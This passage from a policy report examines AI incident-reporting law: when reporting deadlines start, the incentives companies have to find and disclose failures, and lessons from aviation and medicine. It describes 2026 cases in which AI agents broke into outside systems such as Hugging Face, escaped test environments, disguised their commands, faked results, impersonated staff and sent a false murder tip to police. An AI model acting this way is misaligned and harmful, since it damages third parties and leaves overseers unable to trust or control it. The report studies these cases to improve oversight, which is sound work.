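| Drop the injury condition for loss of control | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Drop the catastrophic-risk condition for deception | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered without evidence of deception |
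| State expressly that internal use counts | No change | No change | No change |
| Add the federal definition of a control incident | Covered | Covered if significant | Arguable |
| Add unauthorized access to an outsider's systems | Covered | Probably not, since the form was public | Covered |

The requirement of harm was the biggest obstacle to applying the rules to the breach. Because of it, the breach could not count as loss of control, which left only the deception provision, and that did not naturally describe what had happened. Proving deception was the second obstacle, because it depended on the agents' transcripts. Only OpenAI held these, and outsiders learned what was in them five weeks after the company's first disclosure.

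SB 53 already applies to internal models, so overlooking internal use explains less of California's failure than one might expect. The gap is more serious in duties that begin when a company releases a model. A duty to publish a safety report on release would not have covered the research model behind most of the breach, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Kara recommends that reporting rules expressly cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

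Internal use was a larger problem inside OpenAI, which had not applied the monitoring it used on many of its training runs and most internal coding agents to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so reporting under the better definitions in the table would still have depended on OpenAI's monitoring.

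### The limits of one year's cases

The known cases are not a fair sample of what happened. Kara notes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Anthropic's July disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta later disclosed unauthorized access by its systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. This sequence suggests that the list was incomplete at every stage, though it doesn't prove that one disclosure prompted the next.

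There is also no reliable total of incidents. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. TechRadar used different criteria and counted about 30 disclosed cases, about half of which reached an outside party. The true share that reach outsiders may be much lower, because incidents that leave the company are more likely to come to light. Without a total, nobody can calculate what proportion of incidents a given rule would catch, or how many trivial reports it would also produce.

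The comparison also favours the federal definition of a control incident because NIST, the NSA and CISA published it three months after the breach and about a week after the visa applications became public. The agencies could make sure it covered events they already knew about, whereas California's legislators wrote before any of those events had happened. The 2026 cases mostly involved agents that went beyond a test or a task. They included no known theft of model weights by a foreign government and no model that helped someone build a biological weapon, so they provide almost no evidence of how well the rules would work for those hazards.

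## When does the reporting clock start, and how long should it run?

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. Suppose two laws each give a developer 72 hours to report an incident. If one counts from when an employee notices the incident and the other from when the company's lawyers finish classifying it, the second report could arrive months after the first.

The reporting clock can start at four different moments. The *event* is when the system acts. *Detection* is when someone at the company first sees evidence of the event. *Recognition* is when the company concludes that the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. *Notice* is when the company tells the people affected. Hoefer finds at least three clocks in one case from 2026, in which an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

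Under all the main AI reporting rules, the clock starts only once a company knows something about the event, because it cannot report what it has not seen. The rules differ on what the company must know. None of their reporting provisions sets a deadline for telling the people affected.

### How an unclear hazard delays recognition

People recognize a familiar hazard almost as soon as they detect it. A security team that finds an intruder copying files knows immediately what it has found. When nobody has defined the hazard, the evidence may look like ordinary activity.

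In the Philadelphia case, the model was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An employee who skimmed the log would have seen the model filling in a form, as its instructions allowed. To recognise a problem, the employee would have had to notice that the text was false and was going to the police, and then decide whether a false tip was "destructive".

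Some events also become significant only when they recur. One stray form may be trivial, but twenty show a fault, and it is unclear which one should start the clock. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers incidents, lets a company add similar serious incidents to its report on the first, but the deadlines for the first incident still apply.

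### What "discovers" and "reasonable belief" mean

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The reporting section leaves unclear whether discovery means seeing the event or deciding that it qualifies. A company that needed weeks to decide whether a model's deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" could argue in good faith that it discovered the incident in September, even though it first saw the odd behaviour in July.

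The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became the final RAISE Act, starts its 72-hour clock either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The text does not add "whichever is earlier", so a developer could try to wait for its own determination, although that would make the second starting point useless and a court would probably reject it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and the FRONTIER Act avoid the problem by using only the second starting point.

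The Illinois wording is stricter because the clock starts based on the facts the company has, regardless of what it has concluded from them. A developer therefore cannot delay the start by putting off a meeting. But the facts must point to a critical safety incident, so any vagueness in the definition of that term also makes the deadline vague.

Representative Moran's bill starts the clock when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Read literally, this requires an actual belief, so the clock never starts for a company that should have formed that belief but didn't.

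Under the European Code, the clock starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. This matters when the damage appears at another company. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and the Code's clock would have started only when OpenAI made that link. A company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, but the Code does not specify when such a suspicion counts as awareness.

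The American texts also do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. This would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where warning signs that one team had in May did not reach the managers responsible in July. A legislature could settle this by copying the EPA's rule on employees' knowledge of chemical risks.

The 24-hour deadlines for imminent danger have a drafting fault. In New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the ordinary clock starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, but the 24-hour clock starts only when it "discovers" the danger. A developer with good grounds to suspect that people are about to die might therefore have three days to report instead of one. Using the "reasonable belief" wording for both deadlines would fix this.

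### The periods compared

| Instrument | Clock starts when the developer | First report due | Faster deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | Optional |
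| Illinois SB 315 | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | Optional |
| EU Code of Practice | Becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | None | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
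| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | As necessary |
| Moran bill | Knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity occurred | 7 days, or sooner if the Commerce Secretary decides | For imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm; length left to the Secretary | Required when material information emerges |

California's longer reporting period will soon matter less. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law (National Law Review, 2026). The three states define incidents in much the same way, so a developer covered by all of them will usually have to report within 72 hours anyway. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* notes that New York's new office can also require follow-up reports by rule.

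Under the European rules, a company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so the deadlines do not depend only on how severe the harm is. The drafters probably wanted the fastest reports about harms that can spread while the company investigates.

Getting the starting point wrong could be expensive under both federal bills, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the Moran bill sets the maximum penalty at $2 million a day. If the Commerce Department started the clock at detection and the company started it at recognition three weeks later, up to $42 million in penalties could depend on which was right, although the Secretary would have to consider good faith.

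A regulator will often be unable to tell whether a report is late, because the three state laws require the date of the incident but not the date the developer found it. The Moran bill requires the date or approximate period of discovery. The states should ask for the same, and for the date the developer decided that the event qualified. A regulator could then see which companies take unusually long to classify what they find.

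### Lessons from cybersecurity

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law that covers operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires incident reports in stages. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning needs to include little more than whether the operator suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. A notification with a first assessment of severity and impact is due within 72 hours of awareness, and a final report within a month of the notification. An incident counts as significant if it is *capable* of causing severe disruption, so an operator need not wait for harm to occur before reporting.

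The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives a company 72 hours to report after it reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, and requires supplements when substantial new information emerges. In its proposed rules, CISA accepted that a company might need some preliminary analysis before forming a reasonable belief. It expected technical specialists rather than executives to do this analysis, in hours rather than days. An AI regulator could usefully adopt the same guidance. But CIRCIA's reporting duty depends on the final rule, which was still pending in November 2026, so nobody yet knows how well the 72-hour deadline works.

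CIRCIA also requires a company to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The start of this clock is hard to dispute, because a company knows when it has paid. An AI law could similarly start the clock when a developer stops a test, suspends a training run or withdraws an agent's access because of what the system did. Such a step shows that somebody took the behaviour seriously, even if nobody could yet classify it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told police that it had shut down the automated testing process responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A company could avoid this trigger by letting a worrying system keep running, so the law should also include a trigger based on knowledge.

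Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is *material*, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, so the time from discovery to disclosure depends more on this vague requirement than on the four-day limit.

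Some companies, by contrast, used the form's new heading for incidents they had not yet found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official encouraged them to use a different heading to avoid confusing investors. The SEC had reason to worry about premature disclosures because these filings are public and can move share prices. A confidential report to a safety regulator does less damage if the event turns out to be minor, so there is less reason to wait until the company has decided how serious the event is.

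### Two real timelines

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The model wrote as a possible witness and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The department's website treated the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems but called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

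In the other case, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Neither event is known to have injured anyone, so the state laws would probably not have required a report. Even if they had, the report would have gone to a state agency, and the Philadelphia police and the Australian government might still not have been told. The table therefore applies only the lengths of the deadlines. It assumes that each company recognised the event on the day of detection and owed notice to the body affected. The Medicare dates are ranges because the day of detection in August is uncertain.

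| Period, and a rule that uses it | Philadelphia: found 28 September, told 7 October | Medicare: found in August, told 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (NIS2 early warning) | Due 29 September; missed | Due by 1 September at the latest; missed |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | Due 1 October; missed | Due by 3 September at the latest; missed |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | Due 3 October; missed | Due by 5 September at the latest; missed |
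| 7 days (Moran bill) | Due 5 October; missed | Due by 7 September at the latest; missed |
| 15 days (California) | Due 13 October; met | Due between 16 August and 15 September; met only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August |

In the Philadelphia case, the SEC's period would have ended on 2 October if Anthropic had judged the incident material on the day of discovery. If Anthropic had taken a week to decide, notice on 7 October would have come before the deadline.

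In the police complaint case, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. Anthropic took 72 days to find the incident and another nine to give notice, and the two delays call for different remedies. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by six days. By reviewing its test logs weekly, Anthropic could have found the tip by 25 July, 65 days sooner than it did. In the Medicare case, 44 to 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. A shorter deadline would have helped more there, because OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

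### Speed against accuracy

Fast notice is most useful while an incident is still under way. The victim can fix the vulnerability, other developers can check for the same fault, and investigators can save logs before they are routinely deleted. In the Philadelphia case, early notice would have mattered much more if the tip had got past the spam filter and detectives had started looking for a witness who didn't exist.

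Early reports of a new kind of incident are likely to get the cause wrong. A report written one day after Anthropic discovered its models' three intrusions might have described the models as choosing to attack real companies, without mentioning the mistake that had left the test machines connected to the internet. A regulator acting on it might have restricted the models when the network was the more urgent problem.

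Short deadlines also take time away from containing an incident, since the engineers who understand it are usually the ones containing it. For this reason, the preamble to the EU's NIS2 directive gives handling an incident priority over reporting it.

Staged reporting reduces both problems. The European Code requires the first report to cover basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events, but allows the root-cause analysis to come later. If a company does not yet know something, it records the gap. The Moran bill likewise requires only what the developer knows at the time. Staging does add paperwork, since an incident that took six months to resolve would produce about eight reports under the Code. A small agency could fall behind if many incidents were open at once.

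The initial reports under the state laws are already short, so writing them within 72 hours is not much of a burden. But each must explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer has to finish the legal analysis first. A better first notice would state only what happened and which system was involved, and would be due 72 hours after detection. The developer could have until the fifteenth day to decide whether the event met the definition, and could withdraw the notice if it did not. This would produce more notices about harmless events, but each would take little time to write.

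### A duty to monitor

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident cannot make the company learn of it sooner. That takes a separate duty to look for incidents. The European Code has the most explicit one, requiring companies to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to keep relevant records for at least five years. The Code's reason for tracking this information in advance is that it is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

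New York requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow those frameworks. A company could satisfy this by promising to review its logs twice a year. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, but in the U.S. House of Representatives text the Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Those regulations could limit the time between log reviews for any agent that can reach outside systems.

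Little public information exists about companies' current practice. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident-response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Such plans help once someone has raised an alarm, but in Philadelphia nobody raised one for ten weeks.

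A monitoring duty is hard to apply to undefined hazards, because software must do most of the reviewing and its designers have to specify what it should flag. A filter for hacking would have missed a politely worded message to the police. Regulators could require staff to read a random sample of transcripts as well. A law could also start the clock on the day when reasonable monitoring would have found the incident, so that a company gained no extra time by failing to look. The regulator would have to prove what reasonable monitoring was, which will be hard until developers have some common practice to use as a comparison.

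## Why would a developer look for its own failures and report them?

A company that reviews its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that does not, and each incident it finds can cost it money. Reporting an incident may lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and new restrictions, while a company that stays silent avoids these consequences unless somebody else discovers the incident. A reporting law therefore has to influence both whether a company looks for incidents and whether it reports them, and a measure that improves one decision can make the other worse.

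### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

In an invented example, a developer finds that one of its agents broke into another company's server during a test. It expects to lose $10 million in damages, legal fees and lost business if the event becomes known, whether it reports the event or someone else exposes it. If someone else exposes it, the developer also pays a $1 million penalty for failing to report, the maximum fine per violation in California. The developer puts the chance of exposure at 20%.

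Reporting costs the developer $10 million. Silence carries a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost $11 million, so its average cost is $2.2 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore stay silent. A legislature could change that decision by doing any one of three things: cutting the cost of reporting below $2.2 million with a safe harbour, raising the penalty above $40 million, or raising the chance of exposure above about 91%.

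Before deciding whether to report the event, the developer had decided to look for it. It thought there was a 30% chance that its logs contained such an event, and the review cost $200,000. If it had not looked, it could not have been punished for failing to report, because the duty begins only when a company knows about an event. It would still have faced a small chance that someone else would expose the event, at an average cost of $600,000. Looking also lets a company repair a flaw before it causes something worse. The last column of the table shows how much the repair of each discovered flaw must save in later losses for the review to be worth its cost.

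| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice | Saving needed per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | $2.2 million | Silence | $0.9 million |
| Safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million | $2 million | $2.2 million | Report | $0.7 million |
| Penalty rises to $50 million | $10 million | $12 million | Report | $8.7 million |
| Chance of exposure rises to 95% | $10 million | $10.5 million | Report | $1.2 million |

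The higher penalty makes the company report what it finds, but also gives it a strong reason not to look. A higher chance of exposure weakens the incentive to look much less, because ignorance no longer protects the company from the $10 million loss. Of the three changes, only the safe harbour improves both the decision to look and the decision to report.

Nobody knows how likely an unreported failure is to be exposed, but the chance may well be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Some of the organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.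 Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's breach became public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

A developer may report a failure because it expects someone else to reveal it. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI agents, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, for answers that did not exist, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Both organizations published accounts on the same day, although no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect.

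Jay Clayton, who chairs the federal Super Intelligence Force, is considering compulsory reporting, but MeriTalk also quotes him telling developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible." Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm but also makes reporting less attractive. In the example, doubling the $10 million loss would add $10 million to the cost of reporting and only $2 million to the average cost of silence. Clayton's vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the government to check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such checks would make unreported failures more likely to be exposed.

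### Duties that discourage looking

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A developer that assesses these risks thoroughly therefore gives the state a dated record of what it knew, and it could avoid having anything to summarise by assessing nothing. A cautious lawyer might suggest discussing the risks instead of writing a formal assessment.

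SB 53 limits this problem by holding developers to their own published commitments, although a company can promise very few assessments.

A minimum testing duty removes much of a developer's choice about whether to look for failures. If every developer must run certain tests before using a model internally, and repeat them after major changes, skipping them is itself a violation, and having the results no longer suggests that the company suspected a problem. For undefined hazards, the duty would also need an open-ended part, such as a minimum number of hours staff must spend reading transcripts.

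Periodic reports can also help if a developer must file them whether or not it has made an assessment. The developer would state which tests it ran, which it skipped and what share of its logs anyone reviewed. A regulator could then question a developer that had looked at very little, even if that developer had found no failures.

Companies that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in cyber insurance, where insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide technical findings that might prove negligence.

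Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and hoped companies would contribute their own records. Eight years later they mostly haven't, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames fear of lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the findings into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to the company's liability. This would probably make products safer, but regulators and competitors would learn little from it.

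### Evidence from aviation and medicine

Since 1976, American aviation has offered protection to people who report their own mistakes. After the crash of TWA Flight 514, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System and NASA agreed to run it, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots can admit mistakes without writing to the agency that can suspend their certificates. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

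The FAA imposes no penalty for a reported violation if certain conditions are met, according to JDA Solutions' *These are the times for all good pilots*. The person must report within 10 days, the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal, and the person can use this protection only once every five years. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule. Accidents are also excluded, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, so the protection mainly concerns events that ended without serious harm.

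The system receives 100,000 reports a year, according to an official notice cited by Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It has received more than two million in total, and JDA Solutions, an aviation consultancy, says that nobody's confidentiality has ever been breached. Wei and Heim say the reports have contained safety information unavailable from any other source.

Railways have had much less success than aviation with a similar reporting system, which NASA also runs. Only 23 of 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports is therefore not enough to make companies take part. Wei and Heim attribute some of aviation's success to the FAA involving the industry early in the system's design.

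In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. These studies mainly concern health workers, so they show that serious events can go unreported even when the person who sees them has no product to protect. But health workers gain little from filling in a form and may be unsure that the drug caused the reaction, so the figures do not predict how often an AI company would fail to report.

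Later work supports combining voluntary reports with a legal duty to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in 2024 that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's central database. The estimate does not measure how many events go unreported.

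Wei and Heim examined nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because someone who fears a fine will not voluntarily report a mistake. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which mostly cover serious harm. Voluntary systems collect near misses and tend to work better under an agency that cannot punish anyone.

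Near misses are worth collecting partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if their reports were protected from legal discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but this one fits the reluctance that McGregor has seen among AI companies.

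Compulsory reporting can work without immunity when the event is easy to define. One of the studies Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. AI developers will find more such loopholes because the definitions of reportable AI incidents are much less exact.

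### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anonymity protects pilots better than it would protect AI developers, because there are many thousands of pilots but, by Khan's count, only roughly five frontier laboratories. A pilot can be hard to identify among 100,000 anonymous reports, but a report that an agent broke into a platform for sharing AI models would immediately identify OpenAI. Removing details only partly solves this problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that categories must be fine enough to distinguish incidents, yet rare combinations of categories can reveal who was involved.

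Trade secrets are also a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. A pilot who admits to misreading an instrument gives away nothing valuable, but a useful report on an AI agent may describe the developer's training methods or a weakness that attackers could exploit. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fears about intellectual property led to under-reporting. Wei and Heim also note that competition between AI companies may discourage sharing, and that labour unions, which help the FAA run some of its other voluntary programmes, are virtually absent from the AI industry.

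The legal incentive to report is also different. The FAA can protect an individual's certificate because it controls the penalty. California fines a developer only for breaking the duties in SB 53, such as reporting on time or following its own safety framework, and not for the incident itself. It could waive a fine for a framework violation that a report revealed, but in the example nearly all the developer's losses come from customers, victims and bad publicity. An AI safe harbour that copied aviation's would therefore give developers little reason to report unless it also affected civil lawsuits.

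European aviation is a closer model in one respect, because it combines a legal duty to report with protection for those who do. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 provides for both compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports, and supports a "just culture" in which honest mistakes do not normally lead to punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. This approach does not, however, solve the problem of having so few firms.

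### GovAI's proposal and the objection to immunity

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommended that governments make near misses reportable and test safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. It also recommended that governments specify what data developers must preserve, require developers to plan repairs, and have someone check that the repairs were made. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

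These proposals work best together. A compulsory near-miss report shows that a company knew of a flaw before anyone was hurt, and a plaintiff would need that evidence to prove negligence after a later accident. If lawmakers required these reports without adding legal protection, companies would have a strong reason to look less closely or write less down. Preservation rules would stop a company from discarding the evidence, and a pilot would let officials see whether protection produced more informative reports before making it permanent.

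The main objection to immunity is that it shields negligence. Khan calls liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, the backstop for the other duties in a federal framework. If a developer could escape liability for a dangerous flaw by reporting it, even without repairing it, the regulator would be better informed, but victims would bear the losses caused by the developer's carelessness.

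A conditional safe harbour would reduce a developer's incentive to avoid looking for its own failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one modelled on existing rules for companies that discover their own violations through systematic audits. These companies receive reduced penalties or immunity if they disclose promptly and correct the problem, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The duty to correct matters most, because a company that reported a flaw but ignored it would lose its protection.

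The exception for serious cases is hard to apply to undefined hazards. When a company reports an odd behaviour, it may not know whether the behaviour will prove serious, so it can't be sure of protection when it most needs it. Lawmakers could instead make protection depend on what the company knew, how quickly it reported and what it did next. They could exclude cases of actual harm from protection, as aviation excludes accidents.

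The law could also limit how others use a report without cancelling anyone's claim. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence but allow a victim to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. This would protect companies less than immunity does, and reporting might still be worse for them than staying silent. Near misses are the best place to start because this protection would probably be enough for them. There is no victim to compensate, and the main fear is that the report will appear in some future case.

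IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports liability protection and suggests a kind of bond for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay in advance and gradually get the money back if they participated in good faith. A developer that stayed silent could then lose money even if no incident came to light. But somebody would have to decide whether a company that reported nothing was acting in bad faith or had nothing to report.

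### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Confidentiality reduces the publicity that a report brings. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and agencies must consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety when they share a report with other parts of government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The exemption alone does not prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit.

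Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to both engineers and prosecutors because it records what failed and what the company knew. Representative Moran's federal bill would protect sensitive information and encourage good-faith reporting, but it would also let the Commerce Department share reports with law enforcement, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Police may need that information if people are in danger. In other cases, sharing reports only with agencies that agree not to use the report itself for punishment would preserve more of the incentive to be frank.

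Too much secrecy would prevent other developers from fixing the same flaw. NASA publishes lessons from its reports without naming the people involved. An AI regulator could likewise describe how an agent escaped without giving the model, the victim or the exact date. There are so few laboratories, though, that some readers would still guess which one was involved.

Whistleblowers inside a company raise the chance that an unreported failure is exposed. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making disclosures, and from retaliating against those who do (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). In the invented example, if better employee protection raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed to make silence cost as much as reporting would fall from $40 million to $10 million.

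That protection is narrow. A critic quoted in the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that it covers only certain people in certain parts of a company, and only threats related to catastrophic damage. Some safety organizations, including some funded by AI firms, answered that too much compulsory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage. That concern supports protecting trade secrets, but it is a weak reason to deny protection to an employee who reports confidentially to a regulator.

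Limiting protection to reports of catastrophic threats is a particular problem for undefined hazards. The OpenAI team that saw an agent using an improvised message board in May 2026 could not have known that agents would break into Hugging Face in July. An employee who reported such behaviour to the state might have struggled to show that it involved a catastrophic risk. Protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a model has escaped its operator's limits would cover such a case.

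### Why fewer reports may not mean safer models

Fewer reports can mean that models have become safer or that their failures have become harder to see. Agents in the Hugging Face case sometimes disguised the commands they ran, so a later model might lead to fewer reports because it was better at disguising its commands. Companies might also search less for failures, define incidents more narrowly or hide more of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence of safety.

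A rise in reported incidents is also ambiguous. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Schwab and colleagues quote these figures but warn that such monitors are incomplete. More people used AI in 2025, and more journalists were writing about its failures. A successful safe harbour would also increase the number of reports without making any model more dangerous.

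Criminologists call the offences missing from official records the *dark figure* of crime. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents and gives an example of outside data reducing the figure. A dataset from Transluce, an AI research group, moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025.

A regulator can use such outside data to estimate how many incidents companies miss. Suppose companies report 40 incidents one year and 20 the next. Incidents may have fallen from 100 to 50, with companies reporting 40% each year, or there may have been 100 in both years, with the share reported falling from 40% to 20%. Suppose outside researchers independently find 10 of the second year's incidents. If companies reported four of those 10, they are probably still reporting about 40% of all incidents, which means incidents fell. If they reported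 only two, the share is probably about 20%, which means the number of incidents stayed about the same.

Numbers this small could easily mislead the regulator. Even if companies were still reporting 40% of incidents, there would be about a one in six chance that their reports included two or fewer of the 10. The outsiders' sample would also be skewed towards incidents with effects outside a company, and the regulator would have to make the comparison itself because the reports are confidential. In aviation, many separate sources record collisions with wildlife, so a study that Wei and Heim cite could estimate that 91% of these collisions are reported to the FAA.

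Incident reports are more useful when they state how much activity they cover. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Another laboratory could compare its own rate with that figure if it ran similar tests and monitored them as closely. *Deviant Machines* also recommends counting near misses, the cases that safeguards contained. If reported near misses fell sharply while incidents that reached outsiders stayed level, the regulator should suspect that companies had stopped noticing the near misses.

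Companies can also test their monitoring by planting harmless imitations of known failures in their logs and counting how many their staff and software catch. If the catch rate stays at 90% while real reports fall by half, it becomes more plausible that the models are failing less often, at least in ways that resemble the planted failures.

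## Can developers be compelled to join an oversight body?

A regulator can learn about a new kind of failure from an incident report, but someone then has to write a rule that every developer must follow. If only the legislature can do that, it has to pass another law each time AI systems fail in a new way. A compulsory oversight body avoids this because its own experts write the technical rules and revise them as they learn. The legislature decides which companies must belong, which agency supervises the body and how the body makes decisions, but it doesn't have to describe the hazard in advance.

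The American power grid has a body of this kind. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in Metcalf, California. No standard required power companies to protect substations from such an attack. The following March, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the private body that writes the grid's reliability standards, 90 days to propose one. NERC did so in May, and FERC approved the standard in November. A 2005 law had already set up this arrangement, so Congress did not have to act. Even so, approval came 19 months after the attack, and the hazard was easy to understand once the attack had happened. An AI body might have to write rules while its experts still disagreed about what had gone wrong.

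NERC is a supervised *self-regulatory organization* (SRO), a private industry body that makes legally binding rules for companies under government supervision. Most of the AI proposals are modeled on a different SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision.

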